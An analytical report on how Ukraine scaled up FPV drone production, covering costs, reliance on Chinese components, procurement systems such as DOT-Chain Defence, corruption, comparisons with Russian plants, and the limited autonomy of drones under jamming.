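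Although FPV drones need little labour to build, Buchatskiy says the biggest makers took two or three years to reach their current volumes. They had no venture capital and relied on state contracts and their own money. One nearly went broke while working out of a garage, before it grew large enough to open a factory in Germany. She says computer-controlled cutting machines are hard to get, but considers the supply of components a bigger problem.

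By 2024 the industry could assemble more drones than the state could pay for. An association of Ukrainian defence manufacturers found that makers of drones and electronic warfare systems ran at 37 per cent of capacity that year because they lacked government contracts, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *A First Point View*. Firms had built more capacity than their orders required. They could hardly have afforded to do so if each new production line had needed expensive machinery.

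### Did the price fall as output grew?

The cost of many manufactured goods follows a learning curve, falling by a steady share *r* each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles. After *n* doublings, the cost is (1 − *r*)^*n* of the original. A learning curve for drones would suggest that their makers were getting better at building them. Without one, any savings probably came from cheaper parts.

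The output estimates in Hospodářské noviny add up to about 300,000 Ukrainian FPV drones by the end of 2023 and 5 million by the end of 2025, which is about four doublings. Escadrone's $284 is a reasonable starting price. If costs had fallen 10 per cent with each doubling, a similar drone would have cost about $186 at the end of 2025, or $116 if they had fallen 20 per cent. But Just Security's more recent estimate is $300 to $400, and the Ukrainian news site Vector lists a model from the manufacturer BlueBird at about $360 in 2026.

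That comparison is unfair to the manufacturers, because the drones have changed. BlueBird's model has 10-inch propellers and is larger than Escadrone's. razomua.media's *Cost as a Strategic Tool* cautions against averaging prices even within one class of drone, because the models differ technically. In early 2024 a 7-inch Escadrone drone with a larger battery cost more than $500. If BlueBird's drone is at least as capable, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by more than a quarter in two years, or about 8 per cent per doubling over four doublings. That would be a slow learning curve, and two models from two firms are weak evidence for it.

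The clearest fall came earlier, when Escadrone brought its 7-inch model down from $500 to $284, which the company attributed to getting the most out of existing designs. Tollast attributes falling prices to a flood of Chinese components, which made some FPV drones cheaper than unguided artillery shells. Both may have contributed, but faster assembly could not have saved much. At an assumed wage of $5 an hour, three to eight hours of labour cost $15 to $40, so halving the working time would save at most $20 on a $400 drone.

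Ukraine's pricing rules may also have kept drone prices from falling. According to LB.ua (2026), before selling a drone to the military, a manufacturer must submit an itemised list of components and production costs to an authorised institution, which validates the price. A firm has less reason to cut costs when its price depends on the costs it declares.

There is good evidence that cheaper parts lowered the price until early 2024, but only weak evidence of a learning curve afterwards. Chinese factories may still have been learning, since they gain experience with every motor and battery they sell, and Ukraine's orders were only part of their business.

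### How much of a Ukrainian drone is Ukrainian?

Almost all the drones in Ukrainian service in 2022 were finished Chinese products. The Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine imported 530,000 drones that year, 97 per cent of them from China. Ukraine itself made a few thousand. The import total is uncertain because Ukraine had no separate customs category for drones until 2023.

Two years later the defence ministry reported that Ukrainian firms had assembled 95 per cent of the drones supplied in 2024. Customs data suggest a lower share. OSW counts nearly 600,000 light drones imported from China that year, 98 per cent of all drone imports under 7 kilograms. Ukraine itself made 2.2 million drones, so about one new drone in five arrived from China fully built. Most of the imports were camera drones for reconnaissance, and the ministry's figure probably leaves out many that volunteers bought.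 Buchatskiy says the state can't buy DJI's Mavics at scale and depends on volunteer networks for them.

Dependence on China falls as drones get heavier. China supplied about 32 per cent of imported drones between 7 and 25 kilograms and 9.5 per cent of those above 25 kilograms.

The customs figures for drone components leave out many imported parts. Imports of drone components rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135.5 million in 2024, according to the Snake Island Institute, but the 2024 total is only about $62 for each drone Ukraine made that year. The parts cost far more than that, so many must enter under other customs headings. Lithium-ion cells and packs, for instance, are counted separately, and their imports grew from 23 million to 56 million pieces over the same period.

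The Snake Island Institute found that the Chinese share of Ukraine's drone component imports fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, with EU suppliers making up most of the rest. But this may overstate Ukraine's independence from China, since 29 of the 30 manufacturers it surveyed named China as a main source of components. Parts in the drone customs category may have shifted to Europe while motors and chips under other headings did not, or some European sellers may be reselling Chinese goods.

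What Ukrainian firms do at home varies by part:

| Part | Work done in Ukraine | What firms still import |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Cutting and moulding, for most drones | Carbon fibre |
| Motors | Assembly, on a growing scale | Magnets, copper wire, winding machines |
| Flight and speed controllers | Design, soldering and programming | Chips and most bare circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | Design and assembly by at least four firms | Lenses and sensors |
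| Batteries | Packs built from cells | Cells |
| Fibre-optic reels | Machining, winding and fitting to the drone | The fibre and most of the electronics |

Ukraine has gone further in making its own flight controllers than most other drone parts, which Buchatskiy credits to the country's software and engineering talent. But nearly every one still uses a Chinese chip that writes speed, height and battery level over the pilot's video feed. Western and Japanese companies don't make an equivalent because too few customers want one. Other Chinese chips have substitutes, but they cost more. A Chinese power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents in bulk, while a similar one from a German or American company may retail for $1 to $1.50. Tollast found that a set of flight and speed controllers that met US rules against Chinese parts cost about $180 in 2025, compared with $70 for a Chinese set.

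Cameras are the main exception on price. Thermal cameras from the Ukrainian firms Odd Systems and SeekUAV cost about as much as the Chinese model they compete with, and less in large orders. Chinese products still make up an estimated 90 per cent of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine.

In March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy Drone presented 1,000 FPV drones that it described as wholly Ukrainian, though the Snake Island Institute points out that they still contained Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. Local production undercut Chinese makers on price, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine Is Making FPV Drones Without Chinese Parts And At Lower Cost*, which relays a Forbes report. At the 2025 rate of production, 1,000 drones is about three hours' national output. In a broader study cited by the Kyiv School of Economics, 38 per cent of makers of drones, electronic warfare equipment and other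 systems used more than half Ukrainian or Western components.

Ukraine's tax law slowed local production of components. Since 2023 Ukraine has exempted imported finished components from duty and value added tax, which helped firms assemble more drones quickly, but the tax still applies to raw materials and smaller parts such as motor magnets. A finished Chinese motor could therefore cost a firm less than the parts to make one. Buchatskiy also blames Chinese pricing, which she sees as a deliberate attempt to stop Ukraine from learning to make components. The government now also encourages local production by offering long-term contracts to manufacturers whose components are more than half Ukrainian by value.

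### China's export controls

China has restricted sales in steps, and its rules formally apply to Russia too. The Snake Island Institute lists the main ones:

- In April 2022 DJI, the largest maker of camera drones, stopped direct sales to both countries.
- In June 2023 the government banned exports of long-range drones over 7 kilograms to both.
- In September 2023 it began to require licences for drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment.
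- In September 2024 it restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
- In April 2025 it added licences for several rare earths and for some neodymium magnets.

Ukrainian output kept growing because parts arrived by other routes. Tollast reports that China's direct drone shipments to Russia over six months were worth $14.5 million, 72 times the value of Kyiv's direct purchases. (He dates this to 2024, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023.) Ukraine's direct purchases would then have come to about $200,000, a small sum for a country that imported hundreds of thousands of Chinese drones. OSW explains that most of the goods arrive through third countries, especially Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine grew from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024 and reached €422 million in the first seven months of 2025.

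The head of Vyriy Drone estimated that buying parts through third countries adds 1 or 2 per cent to the price, and described delay as the greater problem. In the Snake Island Institute's survey, 40 per cent of manufacturers reported late deliveries from China. The September 2024 rules limited shipments of motors, cameras and radio parts by parcel post, which hurt small firms in particular.

Observers disagree about how dangerous this dependence is. OSW thinks restrictions on Ukraine alone would do little and a Chinese embargo on every country is unlikely. Buchatskiy estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of Ukrainian manufacturers don't regard China as a threat, because it earns too much from them. But Chinese suppliers also sell to Russia, which can outbid Ukraine or buy the factory. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the drone maker TAF, was negotiating for the whole output of a plant that made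 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the plant itself. The manufacturers' view also assumes that Beijing will keep putting sales first. So far Beijing has allowed enough trade for both armies to keep expanding their drone fleets, and that may be what it wants.

### Shortages and how long they lasted

The supply of flight controllers recovered fastest. In early 2024 Ukrainian makers found Chinese ones extremely hard to get, and some components tripled in price. By 2025 Ukrainian firms were assembling their own, and a Ukrainian supplier was selling Chinese sets of flight and speed controllers for $70. The shortage had eased in about a year, though the chips on the Ukrainian-assembled boards were still foreign.

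Motors became scarce when Russian firms bought Chinese production lines to move them to Russia. Buchatskiy says Ukrainian makers can lose access to a line for a year at a time, until the supplier finishes the Russian order and offers them the remaining capacity.

Thermal cameras jumped in price in mid-2025, with high-end infrared modules in the US market rising from $400–500 to more than $1,500. China produces over 80 per cent of the world's germanium, which is needed to make thermal sensors, and has restricted its export. Ukrainian camera makers can compete on assembly, but they cannot avoid these restrictions.

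Magnets are even harder to source outside China. After China's April 2025 rules, customs approval could delay a shipment for weeks, and by mid-2025 industries around the world reported shortages. One of Tollast's interviewees said drone buyers could insist on magnets from elsewhere but would pay ten times as much. Others, including a representative of a magnet company, doubted that supply could recover soon. European manufacturers expected to make 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers, while China made an estimated 300,000 tonnes in 2024.

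Battery cells are easier to replace, because South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have large producers. Ukrainian packs made with cells from these countries cost about the same as foreign packs. The risk is that supply stops suddenly. Late in 2024 China cut off the battery supply of Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to its customers.

The fibre shortage was still getting worse in 2026. Both armies adopted fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2025, and OSW estimates that about 90 per cent of the optical fibre on the Ukrainian market comes from China. Ukrainian buyers told Tollast's sources that Russians had outbid them even after a supplier had accepted the Ukrainian offer. Ukraine exempted the cable from customs duties in June 2025 to bring costs down, but a year later the world price was rising fast.

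### Small orders from large industries

Much of the growth in Ukraine's drone production was possible because it needed so little from the industries that supply the parts. The 3 million FPV drones made in 2025 needed 12 million motors. If each motor held 20 grams of magnet, a generous assumption, they used 240 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent of China's annual magnet output. Magnets became a problem because of politics, since China could have supplied the Ukrainian drone industry many times over.

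Camera drones differ because Ukraine wanted a large part of the supplier's output. In 2023 it reportedly bought 60 per cent of DJI's worldwide production of Mavics, and early in 2026 Buchatskiy said the front still didn't have enough of them. Nobody in Ukraine has replaced the Mavic the way hundreds of firms replaced the imported racing drone, perhaps because DJI designs it as a single product with its own software, so there is no market in loose parts to build one from.

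Motors are the best measure of how long it takes to create a parts industry. Ukraine had no maker of drone motors in 2023. The start-up Motor-G spent a year and a half on development, began mass production in December 2024 and was approaching 100,000 motors a month by autumn 2025. That is quick for a new factory, and the Snake Island Institute thinks the plant is probably the largest maker of drone motors in Europe. But it made only about a tenth of the motors that Ukraine's FPV drones needed, and it depended on Chinese magnets and winding machines. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that anybody can build one motor, but Chinese manufacturers have spent 30 years learning to make 10,000 identical ones cheaply.

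Ukraine therefore scaled up final assembly within about three years, using parts from an industry that had taken decades to grow. Its own component makers are following some years behind. Robots that need motors, joints or sensors not yet sold in bulk would first have to wait for production of those parts to scale up, which is slower.

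## How do hundreds of small producers make millions of drones?

More than 500 Ukrainian companies make drones, but a handful of them probably account for most of the output. Volunteers and home workshops came first, and small firms still develop many of the new designs. The government pays for the drones but mostly leaves manufacturing to private firms. Since 2025, it has let combat units choose some of the drones directly.

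### From kitchens to companies

In February 2022 a Ukrainian soldier who wanted a drone usually had to find one himself. Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that volunteers bought DJI Mavics in bulk and took them to the front, and that the army needed persuading that drones were worth exploring. FPV drones only came into wide use in the summer of 2023. Volunteer groups such as Victory Drones also trained pilots (Koziuk and Sologoub, 2026, *A peek into game-changing drone industry of Ukraine*).

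Home assembly grew because the army's drone units lacked money. According to OSW, volunteer networks raised money from the public to cover the shortfall, and private assembly projects multiplied as a result. Koziuk and Sologoub describe people building drones in kitchens and garages with parts ordered from AliExpress, a Chinese online shop, and 3D-printing the spare parts.

Founding a company was fairly easy. Andriy Bondarenko, a tech entrepreneur who had never made weapons, and a friend built a prototype exploding ground robot in a month with their own money. Their robots reached the front a month later, without any government contract or approval. Just over a year after that, his company, Ark Robotics, had 60 employees and had released 20 updated versions, according to *Ukraine bets a free market for weapons production can out-innovate Russia*, a late-2024 Wall Street Journal report republished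 by Mint.

OSW counts new companies registered as makers of aircraft and spacecraft, a category it says has grown almost entirely because of drones. The table shows these counts alongside FPV output estimates from Hospodářské noviny.

| Year | New companies | Total new since 2022 | FPV output | FPV drones per new company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | 41 | About 4,000 | About 100 |
| 2023 | 132 | 173 | 300,000 | About 1,700 |
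| 2024 | 183 | 356 | 1.7 million | About 4,800 |
| 2025, to 25 April | 107 | 463 | – | – |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some of these companies make other things and some older firms make FPV drones. Still, the number of new companies grew about ninefold between 2022 and 2024, while output per company grew about fiftyfold, so more of the growth came from bigger firms than from additional ones. Companies kept appearing in early 2025, at a pace that would have meant about 340 in a full year.

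Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Ukraine’s Drone Economy*, by the private intelligence company Grey Dynamics, puts the number of drone makers at fewer than ten in February 2022 and over 500 by 2026. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council counts just over 160 FPV drone makers. Figures of 1,200 to 1,500 refer to the whole defence technology sector, of which drone developers make up about a third, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony potápějí ruské lodě a NATO je chce* (2026).

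### Who makes most of the drones?

Jan-Erik Saarinen, who runs Double-Tap Investments, says in the Kyiv Independent's *Consolidation and capital* that a handful of companies make 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones and that only a few dozen companies are ready for the market. If "a handful" means five, each would have made on average about 640,000 of the 4 million drones produced in 2025, or 53,000 a month. That is plausible, since TAF Industries, one of the largest makers, produces more than 80,000 a month.

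The other 800,000 drones would then come from roughly 500 companies, an average of 1,600 a year each. Home workshops could make only part of that fifth, unless the national total omits many of their drones. Grey Dynamics says volunteer assemblers contributed substantially to FPV output in 2024, but gives no share. Saarinen invests in the sector and expects it to consolidate, so his estimate could be too high. Just Security describes a wider group of 40 to 50 market leaders and says private firms make about 90 per cent of FPV drones.

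The largest makers grew on state contracts. Grey Dynamics reports that TAF increased production from 6,000 to 40,000 drones, presumably per month, during 2024. It credits most of the invention to a middle tier of firms that founders built up with their own capital and state orders. It believes volunteer assemblers add volume, but that Ukraine would lose no important capability without them. That judgement fits 2026 better than 2022, when volunteers were the only people assembling small drones in significant numbers.

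Volunteers still matter as buyers. Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity, plans to buy 16,500 long-range drones in 2026 for $34 million, according to Koziuk and Sologoub. At about $2,000 each, these drones must be much simpler than Fire Point's $50,000 FP-1.

### How an order reaches a factory

The Ukrainian state is the only large buyer of Ukrainian drones, but it spends through several channels, and producers compete in all of them. Most drones still come through central orders, for which the General Staff lists what the army needs and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contracts. From January 2025 the defence ministry also gave brigades $60 million a month to spend directly, enough for 150,000 FPV drones at $400 each if they had bought nothing else. The drone maker DEVIRO expected at least half of its 2026 contracts to be directly with units, according to *We have two strategies for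 next year* (2025), a Censor.NET report on drone makers' plans.

DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that opened in mid-2025, lets a unit choose the drones while the agency handles the purchase. An order moves like this:

1. A soldier logs in, picks a model from the catalogue and places the order. The unit needs no written report and no approval from a senior officer.
2. The Defence Procurement Agency signs a contract with the manufacturer and pays it from the state budget.
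3. The manufacturer ships the drones. This takes eight days on average if they are in stock and about six weeks if it has to build them.

Another Censor.NET report, *Military receives over million drones through DOT-Chain Defence in year*, describes the first two steps, and LB.ua's *Кожен пятий закуплений АОЗ дрон постачається через DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) gives the delivery times. DOT-Chain Defence began as a pilot for 12 units and served about 500 by October 2026.

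| Date | Products | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Several dozen FPV models | About a dozen |
| February 2026 | About 470 | 135 |
| May 2026 | Almost 800 | Over 200 |
| August 2026 | 1,181 | 300 |
| November 2026 | Over 1,800 | 300 |

By November 2026, units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items, worth over 100 billion hryvnias, through DOT-Chain, according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). The average item cost about $1,500, almost four times the price of an FPV drone, because the catalogue also includes bombers, ground robots and jamming equipment. The platform handled one in five of the drones the agency bought, so central planners still choose the rest.

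Units can also earn drones by hitting targets. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, a crew submits video of each strike and receives points once officials confirm it. Some targets, such as Russian drone pilots, earn more points. The unit spends its points at Brave1 Market, an online shop run by the government body Brave1. Since 2023, Brave1 has also given grants to inventors and put them in touch with soldiers. Grey Dynamics cites 819,737 confirmed strikes in 2025. By April 2026, 95 per cent of drone units used the scheme, and it had supplied over 181,000 systems that year, worth $310 million.

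The points direct drones to the units that make the most use of them, and the ministry uses the points to learn which models work. But even a good crew earns fewer points on a quiet part of the front, because it has fewer targets. In June 2026 the ministry announced a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for units, called "Basic level" in DSnews.ua's report. This minimum would protect units that the points scheme leaves short.

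### How complaints change the next batch

If a crew's drones keep losing their video signal, DOT-Chain and Army+, an official app for soldiers, send the crew's fault reports straight to a dashboard at the manufacturer. The manufacturer's engineers then change the part or the software for the next production run. If they don't, the crew can order from a competitor the following week. Grey Dynamics says badly rated makers lose orders within weeks.

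Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of reconnaissance and cargo multicopters, says it updates its products every two weeks in this way, according to Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026). This is a company's claim at an arms fair, but drone makers have strong reasons to update quickly. A new battlefield technology stayed useful for about seven months in 2022 but only four to six weeks by early 2025, according to *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

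Those numbers make the six-week wait for drones built to order seem like a serious weakness, since a drone could be out of date by the time it arrives. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief, a US security news site, about a Ukrainian unit that ordered drones no more than a week ahead so that the maker could set them up for the current threat. Warehouse drones arrive almost that quickly, but the maker set them up earlier.

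Just Security reports that some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive. Drones sometimes leave Ukrainian factories closer to kits than finished products, so mass production depends partly on thousands of soldiers who can solder.

### Too many models

OSW reported in 2025 that the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the Ukrainian military that specialises in drones, flew more than 250 different models. Home workshops and small firms had built them in different ways and to different standards. Interchangeable parts from the hobby market make this variety easier to manage, because a crew can often replace a motor with one from another brand. But pilots still have to learn how each model behaves, and uneven quality wastes drones and munitions.

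The ministry tried to impose order in December 2024 by requiring makers to obtain certificates and expert assessments before units could buy their drones. This slowed purchases and gave the officials who issued the paperwork an opportunity to take bribes. The $60 million a month for brigades was partly a response to that failure. Grey Dynamics counts three attempts at certification since 2022 and says each caused delays and corruption. Lyuba Shipovich of Dignitas told The Strategist that her organisation waited nine months for a certificate for a mobile drone repair workshop, even though it had written the certification criteria.

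In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, ordered the General Staff to list only the technical features it needs, without naming a model or manufacturer. Rankings based on strike data and units' own purchases then determine which drones the state buys. He allotted 80 per cent of the money to drones found effective in the data and 20 per cent to new ones, according to UNN's *Fedorov wants to eliminate the "zoo of solutions" in drone procurement*.

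The number of models has kept growing anyway. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approved 650 more models of unmanned aircraft between January and late September 2026, more than two a day (*Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems*, 2026). They included 238 strike copters and 231 fibre-optic drones. Approval only lets units buy a model, so spending could still concentrate on a few successful ones. The ministry hasn't published each model's share of spending, which would show whether it has.

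Grey Dynamics warned that these reforms might not survive Fedorov's departure. By September 2026 he was a former minister (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). DOT-Chain kept expanding under his successor, Yevhen Khmara, and its total deliveries rose from 1.3 million items in October to 1.5 million in November. It is too early to tell whether the 80 per cent rule will also last.

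### Corruption

Secrecy protects factories from Russian missiles, but it also hides prices and contracts. In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies alleged that a group including a member of parliament, local officials and members of the National Guard had taken kickbacks of up to 30 per cent on contracts for drones and jamming equipment. On a $400 drone, 30 per cent would be $120, about the price of its battery. Investigators separately looked into whether Fire Point had inflated its costs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Engineers, missile strikes and high technology* (2026) argues that such scandals make Western politicians less willing to invest in the industry.

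An anonymous industry insider told the Kyiv Independent that state orders go to firms with friends in government, even when their products are worse or overpriced, though companies that lose contracts have a reason to blame favouritism. Buying by combat ranking should make favouritism harder, as long as officials don't adjust the data. Many small producers also complain that the state caps their profit at 25 per cent, which leaves them little to invest in research or new factories.

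### Why the factories were not full

The armed forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, about 38 per cent of the industry's capacity of 8 million. The share was 37 per cent in 2024.

Officials and analysts mostly blame a lack of money for Ukraine's arms makers producing less than they could. In June 2025 Zelensky told a NATO industry forum that Ukraine could make eight million unmanned systems a year but couldn't afford to, Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*. Olena Bilousova of the Kyiv School of Economics said the arms industry as a whole could make $35 billion worth of equipment a year but produced at most about $15 billion, according to NZ Herald's *Arms factory for Europe*.

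The gap is fairly small for FPV drones alone, since another 5 million at $400 each would cost $2 billion. Foreign governments and institutions gave Ukraine's arms industry at least $6.1 billion in 2025, so they and Kyiv could have paid for the FPV factories to run at full capacity if they had put those drones first. But they also had to pay for long-range drones, artillery and air defence.

The army may not have needed 8 million FPV drones either. OSW cites an estimate that one brigade needs about 2,500 a month. At that rate, 100 brigades would need 3 million a year, the number the forces received in 2025. The estimate is old by the standards of this war, and demand has since risen. But it suggests that makers built capacity for a larger market than they had, perhaps because each firm hoped to win orders away from its competitors.

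Capacity is also partly hypothetical. Companies calculate it from the buildings they could put up, the machines they could buy and the people they could hire, according to Ukrainska Pravda, which considers people the main bottleneck. Just Security reports that more than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022 and that one large defence company in Kyiv has more than 700 unfilled technical posts.

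The shortage of people probably matters less for FPV assembly. At three to eight hours per drone, building 8 million a year would take only about 13,000 to 33,000 workers. Engineers are harder to find, and firms that make heavier or newer machines need most of them. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has more orders than it can fill, according to the Ukrainian site Fraza's summary of a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

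### What European money changed

Under the "Danish model", a partner country pays Ukrainian manufacturers for weapons that go to the Ukrainian army. Such payments came to $6 billion in 2025, on top of about $10 billion from the defence ministry's own budget, according to Grey Dynamics. Sweden had helped pay for 400 long-range strike drones in this way by November 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine estimates its defense production potential to reach 60 billion in 2026*.

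OSW puts Ukraine's own spending on domestic drones in 2025 much higher, at 775 billion hryvnias, or about $18.5 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the procurement agency's contracts, which came to about 167 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2025, half the total for the same period a year later. OSW's figure probably includes other weapons.

Partners promised far more for 2026. In February they pledged a record $38 billion in military support, including about $12 billion from Germany with a focus on drones and air defence. Only part of this money will reach drone makers, because it covers many kinds of aid, and it arrives slowly. The Kyiv Independent reported that the EU paid out €1.2 billion on 7 October, but that €15.4 billion of the defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused.

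Slow payment is especially hard on small producers, who must buy parts before they can sell drones. Oschadbank, a state-owned bank, issued $837 million in guarantees to four drone makers under a Dutch scheme, so they could start production before the contracts cleared. In 2026 the procurement agency also began paying effective manufacturers in advance, as *Half million drones for front* (2026) reports. Private investors can't yet replace the state. They put in about $129 million in 2025, including grants, or about $1 for every $47 from foreign governments and public bodies.

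Deliveries grew strongly in 2026, as one would expect if money had been the main limit, but the size of the increase is unclear. Ihor Fedirko, head of an association of Ukrainian arms makers, says in РБК-Украина's *Как FPV-дроны создали в Украине новую оборонную отрасль* (2026) that by April the state had delivered more than 92 per cent of the previous year's FPV volume. If he means the 3 million of 2025, that would be almost 2.8 million in four months, close to the industry's full capacity. That is far more than the doubling Fedorov reported in March, so Fedirko may have been counting orders as well as deliveries.

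Azernews' *Ukraine's defense industry nears production limits despite wartime expansion* (2026) says that by November 2026 the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the arms industry was close to its limits. The Journal cited shortages of money and labour, Russian attacks, and government funding spread over more than 1,300 companies. An adviser to the Ukrainian government told the newspaper that letting commanders buy for themselves scatters money among firms that add little. But that freedom also lets soldiers drop a bad supplier within weeks, so removing it would slow redesign somewhat.

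The article mainly concerned missiles and other complex weapons, and it doesn't show that FPV factories are full. It does show the drawbacks of dispersal as firms grow. TAF divides its work between several cities because that makes it hard for Russia to destroy production with one strike. But each extra site needs its own managers, equipment and deliveries, and landlords are reluctant to rent to arms makers because they fear Russian strikes.

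### Russia's large plants

Russia's best-known drone factory is in the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. It makes the Geran, and its workforce has included vocational students and young women recruited from African countries. Grey Dynamics says the plant makes over 5,500 Shahed-type drones a month and reached its contract target of 6,000 a year ahead of schedule.

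At 5,500 a month, Alabuga would make 66,000 drones a year, about twice outside analysts' estimate of strike drone output for 2025. The count probably includes decoys, which made up about two fifths of Russia's launches in December 2025. Ukrainian intelligence, cited in The Strategist, put Russia's capacity in September 2025 at up to 2,700 Shahed attack drones a month.

The cost of each Geran fell from $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000 in 2025, according to Grey Dynamics. This may explain some of the wide range in published prices, since older estimates would be higher. The fall is much steeper than the available prices show for Ukrainian FPV drones, though part of it must come from making Gerans in Russia instead of buying the drones from Iran. The plant still relies on Chinese components.

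A factory that makes most of a country's long-range drones is an obvious target. Ukrainian drones first struck the zone in April 2024 and have attacked it again since, but Russia went on to launch more Gerans than before. Distance lets Russia concentrate production in a plant as large as Alabuga. Ukraine doesn't have that option, because Russian drones and much heavier missiles can reach every part of the country.

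Russia also has volunteer makers. The clearest example is the Molniya, a crude fixed-wing strike drone of foam and plywood that civilian engineers first built in garages. The state then financed mass production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Early models cost about $300. The Molniya was first reported in combat in May 2024. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2, compared with only about 400 Lancets, a strike drone from an established manufacturer that costs around $50,000.

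In August 2025, Project Archangel, a volunteer network that trains pilots and designs drones, also began helping the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov choose independent developers' designs to produce in larger numbers. Meanwhile Kronshtadt, a drone company that depended on government contracts and presented ambitious plans for swarms, seemed to be heading for bankruptcy. CSIS concludes that Russia lets outsiders invent, then pays to scale up what has already worked in combat.

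### Inventing and multiplying

Fibre-optic drones offer the best direct comparison between the two countries. OSW reports that Ukrainian forces had the first models in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of software that could guide a drone through jamming. Russia sent its own to the front in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's first deliveries came in April 2025. Its many small producers had found the idea early, but no large buyer committed to it.

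In *How Russia mass-produces drones for war in Ukraine* (Shevko, 2025), Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, a former Ukrainian air force officer who works for a defence company, says that Russia generally copies a technology and then mass-produces it through state-controlled enterprises, while private firms drive invention in Ukraine. The Molniya is a partial counterexample, because Russian volunteers invented it. The Geran fits better, since Russia adopted a finished Iranian design, though Russian engineers then added better communications, larger warheads and a jet-powered version.

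Ukraine has also increased production of its cheapest drones at least as well as Russia. According to Koziuk and Sologoub, Ukrainian commanders claim to have 50 per cent more FPV drones than the Russians. Both armies' figures are uncertain, but even matching Russia would be an achievement, because Russia has about four times as many people. A private firm can expand FPV assembly quickly without the money and protection that a state plant gets.

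Russia's advantage is clearer in heavier weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia makes about 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month. Luch, one of Ukraine's leading missile designers, makes just over 1,000 of its Palyanytsia jet drones a year. The main Ukrainian exception is Fire Point, a private company that started in 2022. It claims to build 200 long-range drones a day, which would be about as many aircraft a month as Alabuga produces, but Ukraine publishes no launch counts that would confirm the claim.

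## How much can the drones do without a pilot?

In late 2026 a person still flew almost every FPV drone for most of its journey. Software on a minority of them could take over for the last few hundred metres once the pilot had chosen a target. The main exception is the V2U, a small Russian strike drone that seems to search for targets and attack them without contact with an operator. Long-range strike drones can fly for hours with no pilot, but people usually choose their targets and plan their routes beforehand.

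The word "autonomy" covers several functions, which have advanced at different speeds.

| Function | What the machine does | What people do | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Matches camera images to stored maps, or holds its course when the signal drops | Choose the target and plan the route | Common on long-range drones, limited on FPV drones |
| Target recognition | Marks likely vehicles or people in the video | Confirm and choose the target | Growing, with many errors |
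| Terminal guidance | Follows the chosen target and steers into it | Fly to the area, choose the target, start the attack | In mass production, but on a minority of FPV drones |
| Interception | Tracks an enemy drone in a thermal image; some models also steer the last stretch | Launch, approach and usually decide when to attack | In regular use, share unknown |
| Coordination | Keeps several drones together or divides targets among them | Launch the drones and, in most cases, fly each one | Trials, and one disputed Russian case |

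### Why jamming mattered so much

An FPV pilot depends on two radio links, one that carries commands to the drone and one that brings back its video. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers can't pick out the signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), for which Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes how Russia uses small jammers to protect a tank or gun and large ones to disrupt much wider areas. The small ones work within a few hundred metres, so they cut off the pilot just when the drone needs its last corrections. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and a hill or building can block the signal even without jamming.

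OSW cites estimates that jamming neutralised up to 75 per cent of all the drones both sides used in 2024. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites a New York Times estimate that jamming makes about 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. Neither figure comes with a published method, and the second covers only Ukrainian FPV drones. Even at 75 per cent, an army must launch four $400 drones, worth $1,600, for each one that arrives. At 90 per cent it needs ten, worth $4,000, so a reliable way around jamming would be worth more than the drone.

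### Finding the way without satellites

Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, which long-range drones need more than FPV drones do. Some Ukrainian models work out their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures and terrain data, an industry representative told CSIS. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to the Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian weapons. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, similarly says that most of the autonomous functions seen in Ukraine have existed in American weapons for decades, and that the price and number of drones carrying them have changed most.

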